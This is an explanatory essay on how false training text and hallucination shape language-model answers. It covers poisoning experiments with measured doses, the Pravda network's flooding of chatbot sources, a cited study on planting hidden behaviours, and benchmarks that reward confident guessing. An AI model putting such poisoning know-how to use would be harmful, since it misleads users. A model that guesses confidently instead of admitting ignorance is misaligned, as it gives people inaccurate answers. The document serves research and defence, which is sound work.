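Tian and Rizoiu also tested a rumour that had really circulated. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

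The claim that police had made arson arrests appeared in 15 of the model's 36 answers. It appeared in 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the figure of 183, while others gave 13 or 133. The model often reproduced the claim with a different number, as GPT-J did when it gave 20% as the share of the brain people use.

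A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages containing "24 arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers, although the number was correct. Passages that used the incorrect number, 183, but referred to charges led to no false claims of arrests. A checker that compares figures with a database would therefore pass the more harmful text and reject the less harmful text. The samples are small, with one rumour and three training runs per condition. However, two annotators who didn't know which model had written each answer agreed on every label for arrests.

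### A very small dose of medical misinformation

These experiments used far more false text than training data would normally contain on one subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a much smaller amount, replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts then increased by 4.8%, while results on standard language benchmarks did not change.

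The effect is less surprising given how little of a corpus covers any one medical subject. The training text came from The Pile, a public collection that includes many medical papers. In the study's supplement, Alber and colleagues count how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, and the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. If accurate text about one medicine makes up 0.01% of a corpus, misinformation about it equal to 0.001% of the corpus would be about 9% of all the text on that medicine. If accurate text makes up only 0.0005%, there would be twice as much misinformation as accurate text.

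The other experiments had similar benchmark results. Churina and colleagues found that their models' TruthfulQA scores stayed largely stable after training on false facts. In a further test by Tian and Rizoiu, a model trained on false capitals scored 0.3 points lower on MMLU than its control, a difference that chance could explain. Most developers choose filters by benchmark scores, so they could let in a lot of false text on particular subjects without noticing.

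### What decides which version a model gives

In these studies, the best predictor of whether a model prefers a false answer is the share of false text among texts on the same question. The corpus for Tian and Rizoiu's two smallest models contained 465 true statements about each country. With 500 false statements added per country, or 52% of the total for that country, each model preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000 false statements, or 68%, both models always preferred it. False text's share of the whole corpus matters less. The bushfire posts made up under 2% of the training tokens, but the other passages contained little about arson arrests to compete with them.

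These results support the assumption in Mohri and colleagues' appendix that the probability a model gives an answer follows that answer's share of the training text. The jump from 68% to "always" is also consistent with this assumption, because a direct test records only which answer is more likely.

A claim has to appear several times in the training data before a model can recall it. After that, more copies change little unless the data also contains a rival version. Tian and Rizoiu cite a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, who found that a nearly constant number of documents was enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model of any size. Nothing in a corpus contradicts a hidden behaviour, so that result does not carry over to popular myths like the brain myth, which plenty of other text contradicts.

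False claims that conflict with other facts in the training data should affect a model less, and sometimes they do. The disclaimers in Slocum and colleagues' documents, for instance, worked only on egregious claims. Yet Churina and colleagues found that answers shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, although a model has presumably read far more text that supports the common ones. They don't explain this, and with 52 facts the result may depend on which false alternatives they chose.

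Larger models are not reliably more resistant to false training text. In *Layer of Truth*, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the most false answers when nearly all the text was false. In the guessing game, false picks rose by 14.4 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 3.1 for the one with 3 billion, but they rose by 10.3 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. Within a family, size may help a model keep a false fact from spreading to other answers, but differences between families are larger.

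### How far these doses resemble the web

Most of these experiments added concentrated false text after the model's ordinary pretraining. Churina and colleagues' training text covered only the 52 facts. In Tian and Rizoiu's runs with the two smallest models, false statements made up about 35% of the tokens at the higher dose, and they call these experiments high-exposure. On the web, a popular myth is a tiny fraction of trillions of tokens and appears alongside corrections and clues to the author's reliability. Post-training then changes how the model answers. A 64% error rate in the laboratory therefore doesn't reliably predict how often an assistant will repeat a myth.

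Training on false text last could also exaggerate its effect, since a model may forget that text as it trains on other material. Tian and Rizoiu found that the figure of 183 arrests faded during further training, but the false capitals did not. After 2,048 more updates on text that left out the chosen countries, the model gave false answers to 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

Training on the truth afterwards worked better, though not completely. The corrected model gave the right capital in at least 96% of direct tests. But when the false statements had originally replaced the true ones, it picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 88.4% for a control with the same extra training. It picked correctly in 82.7% of games when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, which is more like training on web text, where the truth is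 usually somewhere in the corpus. Both results come from one small model, so they are only weak evidence that removing false text early is better than correcting the model later.

The doses of false text used in experiments therefore resemble the web most closely for subjects on which nearly all the text is false, and least closely for famous myths that thousands of pages discuss. Alber and colleagues' experiment is the most realistic in scale. Its effect was small but worrying, because a wrong medical answer can injure someone.

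### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a widely discussed case of false text aimed at language models. Its roughly 150 sites republish pro-Kremlin claims. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda* puts its output at about 3.6 million articles. Few people read them. According to the German broadcaster DW, some of the sites have only about 1,000 visitors a month, and analysts suspect that the articles are meant for chatbots.

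In a report for NewsGuard, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48%, and gave no clear verdict in the rest.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute what NewsGuard's test shows. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each one to allow for chance. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only 4 did both.

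Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to very specific prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects with few reliable sources. They argue that if the network had influenced the models' training, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

That last step doesn't follow, because the experiments with known doses show that false training text has the most influence where little true text competes with it. A training effect would therefore also appear mainly on obscure subjects. Both explanations can also be true, because an operator can fill a data void on purpose. Lawfare describes cases of both kinds, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial.

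Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix that all the chatbots could search the web, which is stronger evidence against a training effect. A citation shows that the assistant found the page while answering, but not whether the page was in the model's training data. To separate the effects of search and training, researchers would have to ask the same questions with search switched off, ideally of models trained before and after the network grew. Neither NewsGuard's figure nor the reply to it measures how much the network has changed what models learned.

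Later audits have produced very different numbers:

- A journalist at the German broadcaster NDR found Pravda sites among the sources for 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.
- The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by another Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them, as InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports.
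- The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers each.

Differences in the questions probably explain most of the spread. The last audit deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, so its 70% isn't an estimate of what ordinary users see. The audit does show that current assistants still have the weakness, which the Global Disinformation Index attributes to pages the assistants retrieve.

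Better training data may offer little protection against false text in the prompt, because a model that has learned the right answer can still give a wrong one after reading such text. Han and colleagues gave assistants a false paragraph along with questions that they had answered correctly without it, and measured how often they switched to the false answer. The assistants were usually more likely to switch when the paragraph came from the user than when it appeared in their own earlier turn. A warning about misinformation helped the two proprietary models but made no significant difference to the four open ones. Accurate text in the prompt can also correct a model trained on false text. When Tian and Rizoiu supplied the correct legal distinctions in the prompt, the model trained on the bushfire rumour stopped claiming arrests in all 12 answers.

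Propaganda may enter training data through sources that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as references. A filter that blocks those sites would not remove the Wikipedia articles that cite them.

### What a partial clean-up could gain

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of pretraining text, partly because a Latvian regulator had already restricted access to some of the domains. Its developers believe they were the first to do this. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the state media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These outlets also publish accurate news, so filtering them out also removes some true text.

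How much a filter like this improves a model's answers depends on the text left after filtering. The table uses the rule that a model's answer to a question reflects the balance of true and false text about it, and the assumption that the filter removes no true text.

| False and true passages before filtering | False share before | After removing half the false passages | After removing 90% of them |
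|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 43% | 13% |
| 90 and 10 | 90% | 82% | 47% |
| 20 and 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the brain myth in the example corpus, removing half the false passages is enough to make the truth more likely than the myth. In the second, the filter has to remove about 90% for the same result. In the third, the corpus contains only the false version, so the model will probably keep repeating it until too few passages are left for the model to recall it, and then it may guess.

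Real filters would do worse than this on popular misconceptions, where claim-checkers and site ratings are weakest. Users would gain even less, because current assistants already reject many famous myths after post-training.

A partial clean-up should therefore help most with questions where true and false text are fairly evenly matched and a filter can recognise the false pages, for example because they come from a few known sites. The improvement could be large on those questions but would probably be modest on average across everything people ask, although no published experiment has measured it in a full pretraining run. For subjects with hardly any reliable text, adding accurate pages would do more than deleting false ones. In the third row, 30 new true passages would reduce the false share from 100% to 40%. If those pages were on the open web, assistants that search before answering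 could find them too.

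## Confident falsehoods that clean data would not remove

Suppose a developer deleted every false sentence from a corpus, leaving only truths such as "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". Weidinger and colleagues use these two sentences to argue that a model might still assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". The corpus doesn't show whether Leila has a cat, but it does show that people own cats, and a model has to combine information from different sentences to write anything new. Some of the new sentences will be true and others will be false. Filtering false text out of the corpus cannot prevent these false sentences, called hallucinations, because they were never in the corpus.

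### Why a model trained on true text makes errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on how often models produce confident falsehoods, even if the training text contains no errors. A model that always answered "I don't know" or only repeated its training text would avoid errors, but it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text, which is what pretraining rewards.

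The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. The test for this task is an equal mix of true statements from the source of the training text and false ones picked at random. Any language model can take it. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, that counts as a verdict of "valid". Kalai and colleagues show that

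err ≥ 2 err_valid − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, err_valid is its share of wrong verdicts on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and those statements' share of the source text.

When a model is asked for the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data, there are 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The table shows what the formula guarantees for four possible models, assuming that people who write about this person always give the right date.

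| What the model answers | Wrong verdicts | δ | Guaranteed error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, with equal probability | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always the right date | 0% | 0 | None | 0% |
| Always "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |
| Always the same wrong date | 50% | 1 | None | 100% |

Pretraining pushes a model towards a δ of zero. If δ were larger, scaling the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss, so training would not have reached a minimum. A base model that doesn't know the date therefore tends to spread its probability over all possible dates, and is almost always wrong.

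A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" escapes the limit because its δ is 1. The source text doesn't give that answer, so the model has a high pretraining loss, but it produces no falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else.

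Poor calibration doesn't guarantee truthfulness, though, as the model with one wrong date shows. More generally, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that a model will very probably hallucinate if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, whether or not it is well calibrated. They use an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. True statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and the theory assumes that the model can't tell which unseen statements are true. More training data alone doesn't solve the problem as long as the model keeps making new statements.

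### Facts that appear only once

To estimate the error rate, Kalai and colleagues use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday is stated only once, roughly 20% of further birthday statements should be about people whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

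Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. In their argument, the errors come from birthdays the model has never seen, and the birthdays it has seen once are used only to estimate how many are unseen. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method can get very close to this minimum, though it would have to remember nearly everything it has read. Real models usually need to see a fact several times to remember it, so they should do worse.

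The 20% is a rounded figure for a very large corpus. With N training examples and a share s of facts seen once, the full result for birthdays is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For a perfectly calibrated model and s = 20%, this guarantees an error rate of at least 18% with 100 million examples and at least 8% with a million, but it guarantees no minimum with ten thousand. The share s counts statements, not people. If 1,000 statements cover 200 people once each, 100 people twice each and 60 people ten times each, s is 20%, although 56% of the people appear only once.

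### What the theory assumes

The estimate applies to facts without a pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by observing them, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. A model that has learned to add can write a correct sum it has never seen, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2025 work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) similarly find that one-off details cause unavoidable errors in pretraining but that recurring regularities such as grammar do not. Most facts probably fall in between. For example, a person's name gives some indication of their nationality, so a model can guess nationalities better than birthdays.

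Das and Srivastava list other simplifications in the 2024 version. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the corpus could have produced it, so the theory does not define truth apart from the text. The theory also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that the model writes without a prompt. The 2025 version adds prompts and "I don't know" answers, and it separates valid statements from errors at the start. It still treats every error as equally bad, and it leaves out cases where the right answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned.

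The 20% estimate also assumes that users ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text. Kalai and colleagues say that errors may be even more common when this assumption fails. That seems right for unusual questions, but if users ask mainly about famous people, whose birthdays appear on thousands of pages, a model will be wrong less often than the estimate suggests. The 20% therefore doesn't predict how often an assistant will give a false answer. It is better established that a base model cannot know arbitrary facts it has never seen, and that pretraining rewards it for guessing.

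Weak reasoning, like missing facts, can cause errors that clean data would not remove. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly found one.

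### How deleting pages can lead to more guessing

None of these papers discusses how filtering a corpus affects the number of facts seen once, but the estimate implies that filtering can raise their share. Suppose each of the corpus's 1,000 birthday statements is on its own page, and a developer deletes half the pages at random. About 500 statements remain, and about 150 of them now concern people who appear only once, so the share s rises from 20% to 30%. About 125 people are no longer mentioned at all, and a base model will guess their birthdays.

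Random deletion is the worst case, since a useful filter removes a larger share of the false text than of the true text. But the 90% accurate checker in the earlier example still deleted two true documents for every false one, and a real checker makes most of its mistakes on obscure claims, which tend to have few other copies. Aggressive cleaning could therefore replace some of a model's imitative falsehoods with hallucinations.

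The share of facts seen once isn't a good target for a filter. A developer could reduce it to zero by deleting every fact that appears once, but the model would then be trained on fewer facts. The estimate works only if the corpus is a fair sample of what people will ask about.

Repeating text may reduce guessing. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples cut hallucination by half in some cases. The extra weight makes the model miscalibrated by design, presumably because it moves probability from unseen statements to statements in the training data. Weighting text by source might have the same side effect, but these small, controlled simulations don't show that it would in a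 full pretraining run.

### Why the false answers sound confident

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. The three different dates suggest guessing, but a user who asks once sees a single date with no sign of doubt.

A model can state falsehoods confidently even if it is well calibrated. Calibration concerns the probabilities inside the model, and a model that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 still has to write one of them. It usually writes the date as a plain fact because birthdays appear that way in its training text, since people who don't know someone's birthday rarely write about it.

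Pretraining also discourages hedging more directly. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace with "idk, probably Paris?" The answer is honest and correct, but the model has a very high loss if the corpus phrases it any other way. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, has a lower loss.

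Post-training could teach a model to express its doubts, but it can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were right. Afterwards the match was clearly worse.

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining problem on tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. If it declines the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses and gets 10 of them right, it scores 70 but states 30 falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but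 its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and a model that is 60% sure should answer. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula), and the same model should decline. A developer can check whether a model behaves this way without asking it for a percentage, by comparing its answers at different targets.

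The incentive is real, but the paper doesn't measure how much of models' overconfidence it explains. Developers choose the rewards used in post-training, so they could penalise wrong answers there even if public tests don't. Their models would then rank lower on leaderboards, which may matter a good deal to a company with products to sell. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain.

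### Training a model to state what it knows

Several methods try to reduce false statements after pretraining without changing the corpus. Tian and colleagues had small Llama models write several answers to the same request, such as a short biography of a well-known person. They split each answer into claims and scored it in one of two ways:

- the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, as estimated by an automatic checker
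- the model's own confidence, measured by turning each claim into a question, asking it 20 times and recording how often the most common answer came up.

They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, when asked about people and illnesses that were not in the training set.

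| Version of Llama 2 | Biographies, correct | Biographies, false | Medical answers, correct | Medical answers, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on sample answers | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Meta's own chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Preference training, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Preference training, confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

The test covered new people, so the training can't have supplied the facts about them, and the model must have become better at choosing which claims to make. The same kind of automatic checker produced both the training scores and the test results, which could exaggerate the gain, but human raters also found a large improvement. They judged 85% of the claims in the first Llama model's biographies correct after training with Wikipedia-based scores, up from 58%.

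Confidence scores don't require a reference work, but they measure whether a model's answers are consistent rather than whether they are true. A model that repeats a popular myth in all 20 answers gets a perfect score for it. The method therefore works much better for hallucinations, which tend to vary between attempts, than for imitative falsehoods.

Fine-tuning on text that is certainly true can work less well than this. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with fine-tuning on text the model had written. They filtered the model's text either by checking each claim against Wikipedia or with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. The results below are for biographies by Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained the probe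 on labelled claims about other people.

| Fine-tuning data | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Claims per answer | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 63 | 1% |
| Wikipedia text | 55% | 10 | 27% |
| Model's own text, claims chosen at random | 53% | 13 | 29% |
| Model's own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 70% | 11 | 28% |
| Model's own text, claims that the probe accepts | 77% | 11 | 29% |

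Newman and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia text contains many facts the model doesn't know, so training on it teaches the model to make claims without knowing whether they are true. In their experiments, fine-tuning on accurate summaries of books and films reduced the share of supported claims from 47% to 26% for Llama 2 and from 29% to 21% for Google's Gemma. These results are not a reason to include fewer facts in a pretraining corpus, because a model learns most of what it knows during pretraining.

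The table also shows that the model's answers lost detail, going from an average of roughly 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones to 8 and 2. Some of this loss comes from the experiment's design, since Newman and colleagues kept the training texts equally short to make the comparison fair. About half of the improvement appeared even when they chose claims at random, so shorter answers and more refusals probably account for much of the improvement. Users who want a full biography might not think the added accuracy is worth the lost detail.

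### Teaching rare facts during pretraining

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, object to training models to say "I don't know", because it hides gaps in what the models have learned and can make them refuse questions they could answer correctly. They think many errors concern facts that were in the corpus but were overshadowed by more common ones. If "Brand A's shoes are red" appears a thousand times as often as "Brand B's shoes are blue", a model may simply learn that shoes are red. In one test, a model was asked what Yungay, a town in Peru, is the capital of, and it assigned a higher probability to 28 wrong answers than to the correct one, Yungay Province.

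The method changes these probabilities during continued pretraining, before the model becomes an assistant. It first collects the wrong answers the model most often gives to each type of question. It then trains the model to prefer the true answer over five of these wrong answers, while also training it to predict the true answer in the usual way. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, accuracy rose as follows.

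| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 16% | 49% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 19% | 63% |

The gains are large, but the training examples also came from PopQA, so the gains probably show that the method is good at teaching a model facts it is given, not that the model became more accurate about other facts. Ordinary continued training on the correct answers raised the smallest model's score to 30%, so making the wrong answers less likely added about 8 points. Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in other abilities, although the smallest model's score on one set of reasoning problems fell from 72% to 66%.

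The objection to "I don't know" is reasonable when the fact appeared in the training corpus and the model could learn to recall it. If a birthday was never in the corpus, the model cannot recall it, and "I don't know" is the best answer it can give without outside help.

### Looking the answer up

Outside help usually means retrieval, where the assistant searches the web or a database and answers from what it finds. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucinations. Retrieval suits arbitrary facts particularly well, since one reliable page is enough and the model doesn't need to have memorised the fact. But when a search finds nothing useful, the usual tests still reward a guess. Search also may not help with miscounted letters or other reasoning errors. Tian and colleagues add that a system needs a reliable way to choose between a retrieved page and what the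 model learned in training when the two conflict.

If the retrieved page is wrong, the answer may be wrong too, as the audits of the Pravda network suggest. Developers who rely on retrieval still have to judge which sources to trust. Errors in that judgement are easier to correct in retrieval than in training, because removing a site from a search index takes effect at once, while removing it from a training corpus has no effect until the next model. The assistant can also show users the page and its date. However, a ranking of sites by reliability has the same gaps in retrieval as in training.

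### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, is one of the few tests that distinguish wrong answers from refusals. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. It also includes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Among those questions, this measures how often the model guessed instead of declining.

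Live in the Future, a secondary source, gives these rates for three leading models from the first half of 2026:

| Model | Wrong answer when not correct | Declined or partly answered when not correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 64% |

The last column is 100% minus the first column. All three developers have since announced newer models, for which comparable figures are harder to find.

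GPT-5.5's 86% rate is the share of false answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model answers half the questions correctly, an 86% rate means it gives false answers to 43% of all questions and declines or partly answers 7%. With a 36% rate, it would give false answers to 18% and decline or partly answer 32%. Live in the Future divides the rate by accuracy to get the number of false answers per correct one, which is wrong because the two percentages have different denominators. The questions are also much harder than what most people ask, so none of these figures is an error rate for everyday use.

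One model guesses more than twice as often as another. Differences in the accuracy of their training text are unlikely to explain this, because all three companies train on huge amounts of web text. Post-training is a more plausible cause, but the companies don't publish enough detail to confirm it.

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a narrower test with similar results. The test asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models answered "NA" in 66% of cases and made up an answer in nearly all the others. GPT-5 made up an answer 2.5% of the time, Grok 4 4% of the time, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters 92% of the time. The test shows that some models can recognise a name they have no information about. But because every species was invented,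 a model that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score, so the test does not show how often these models would decline a question about a real microbe that they could have answered.
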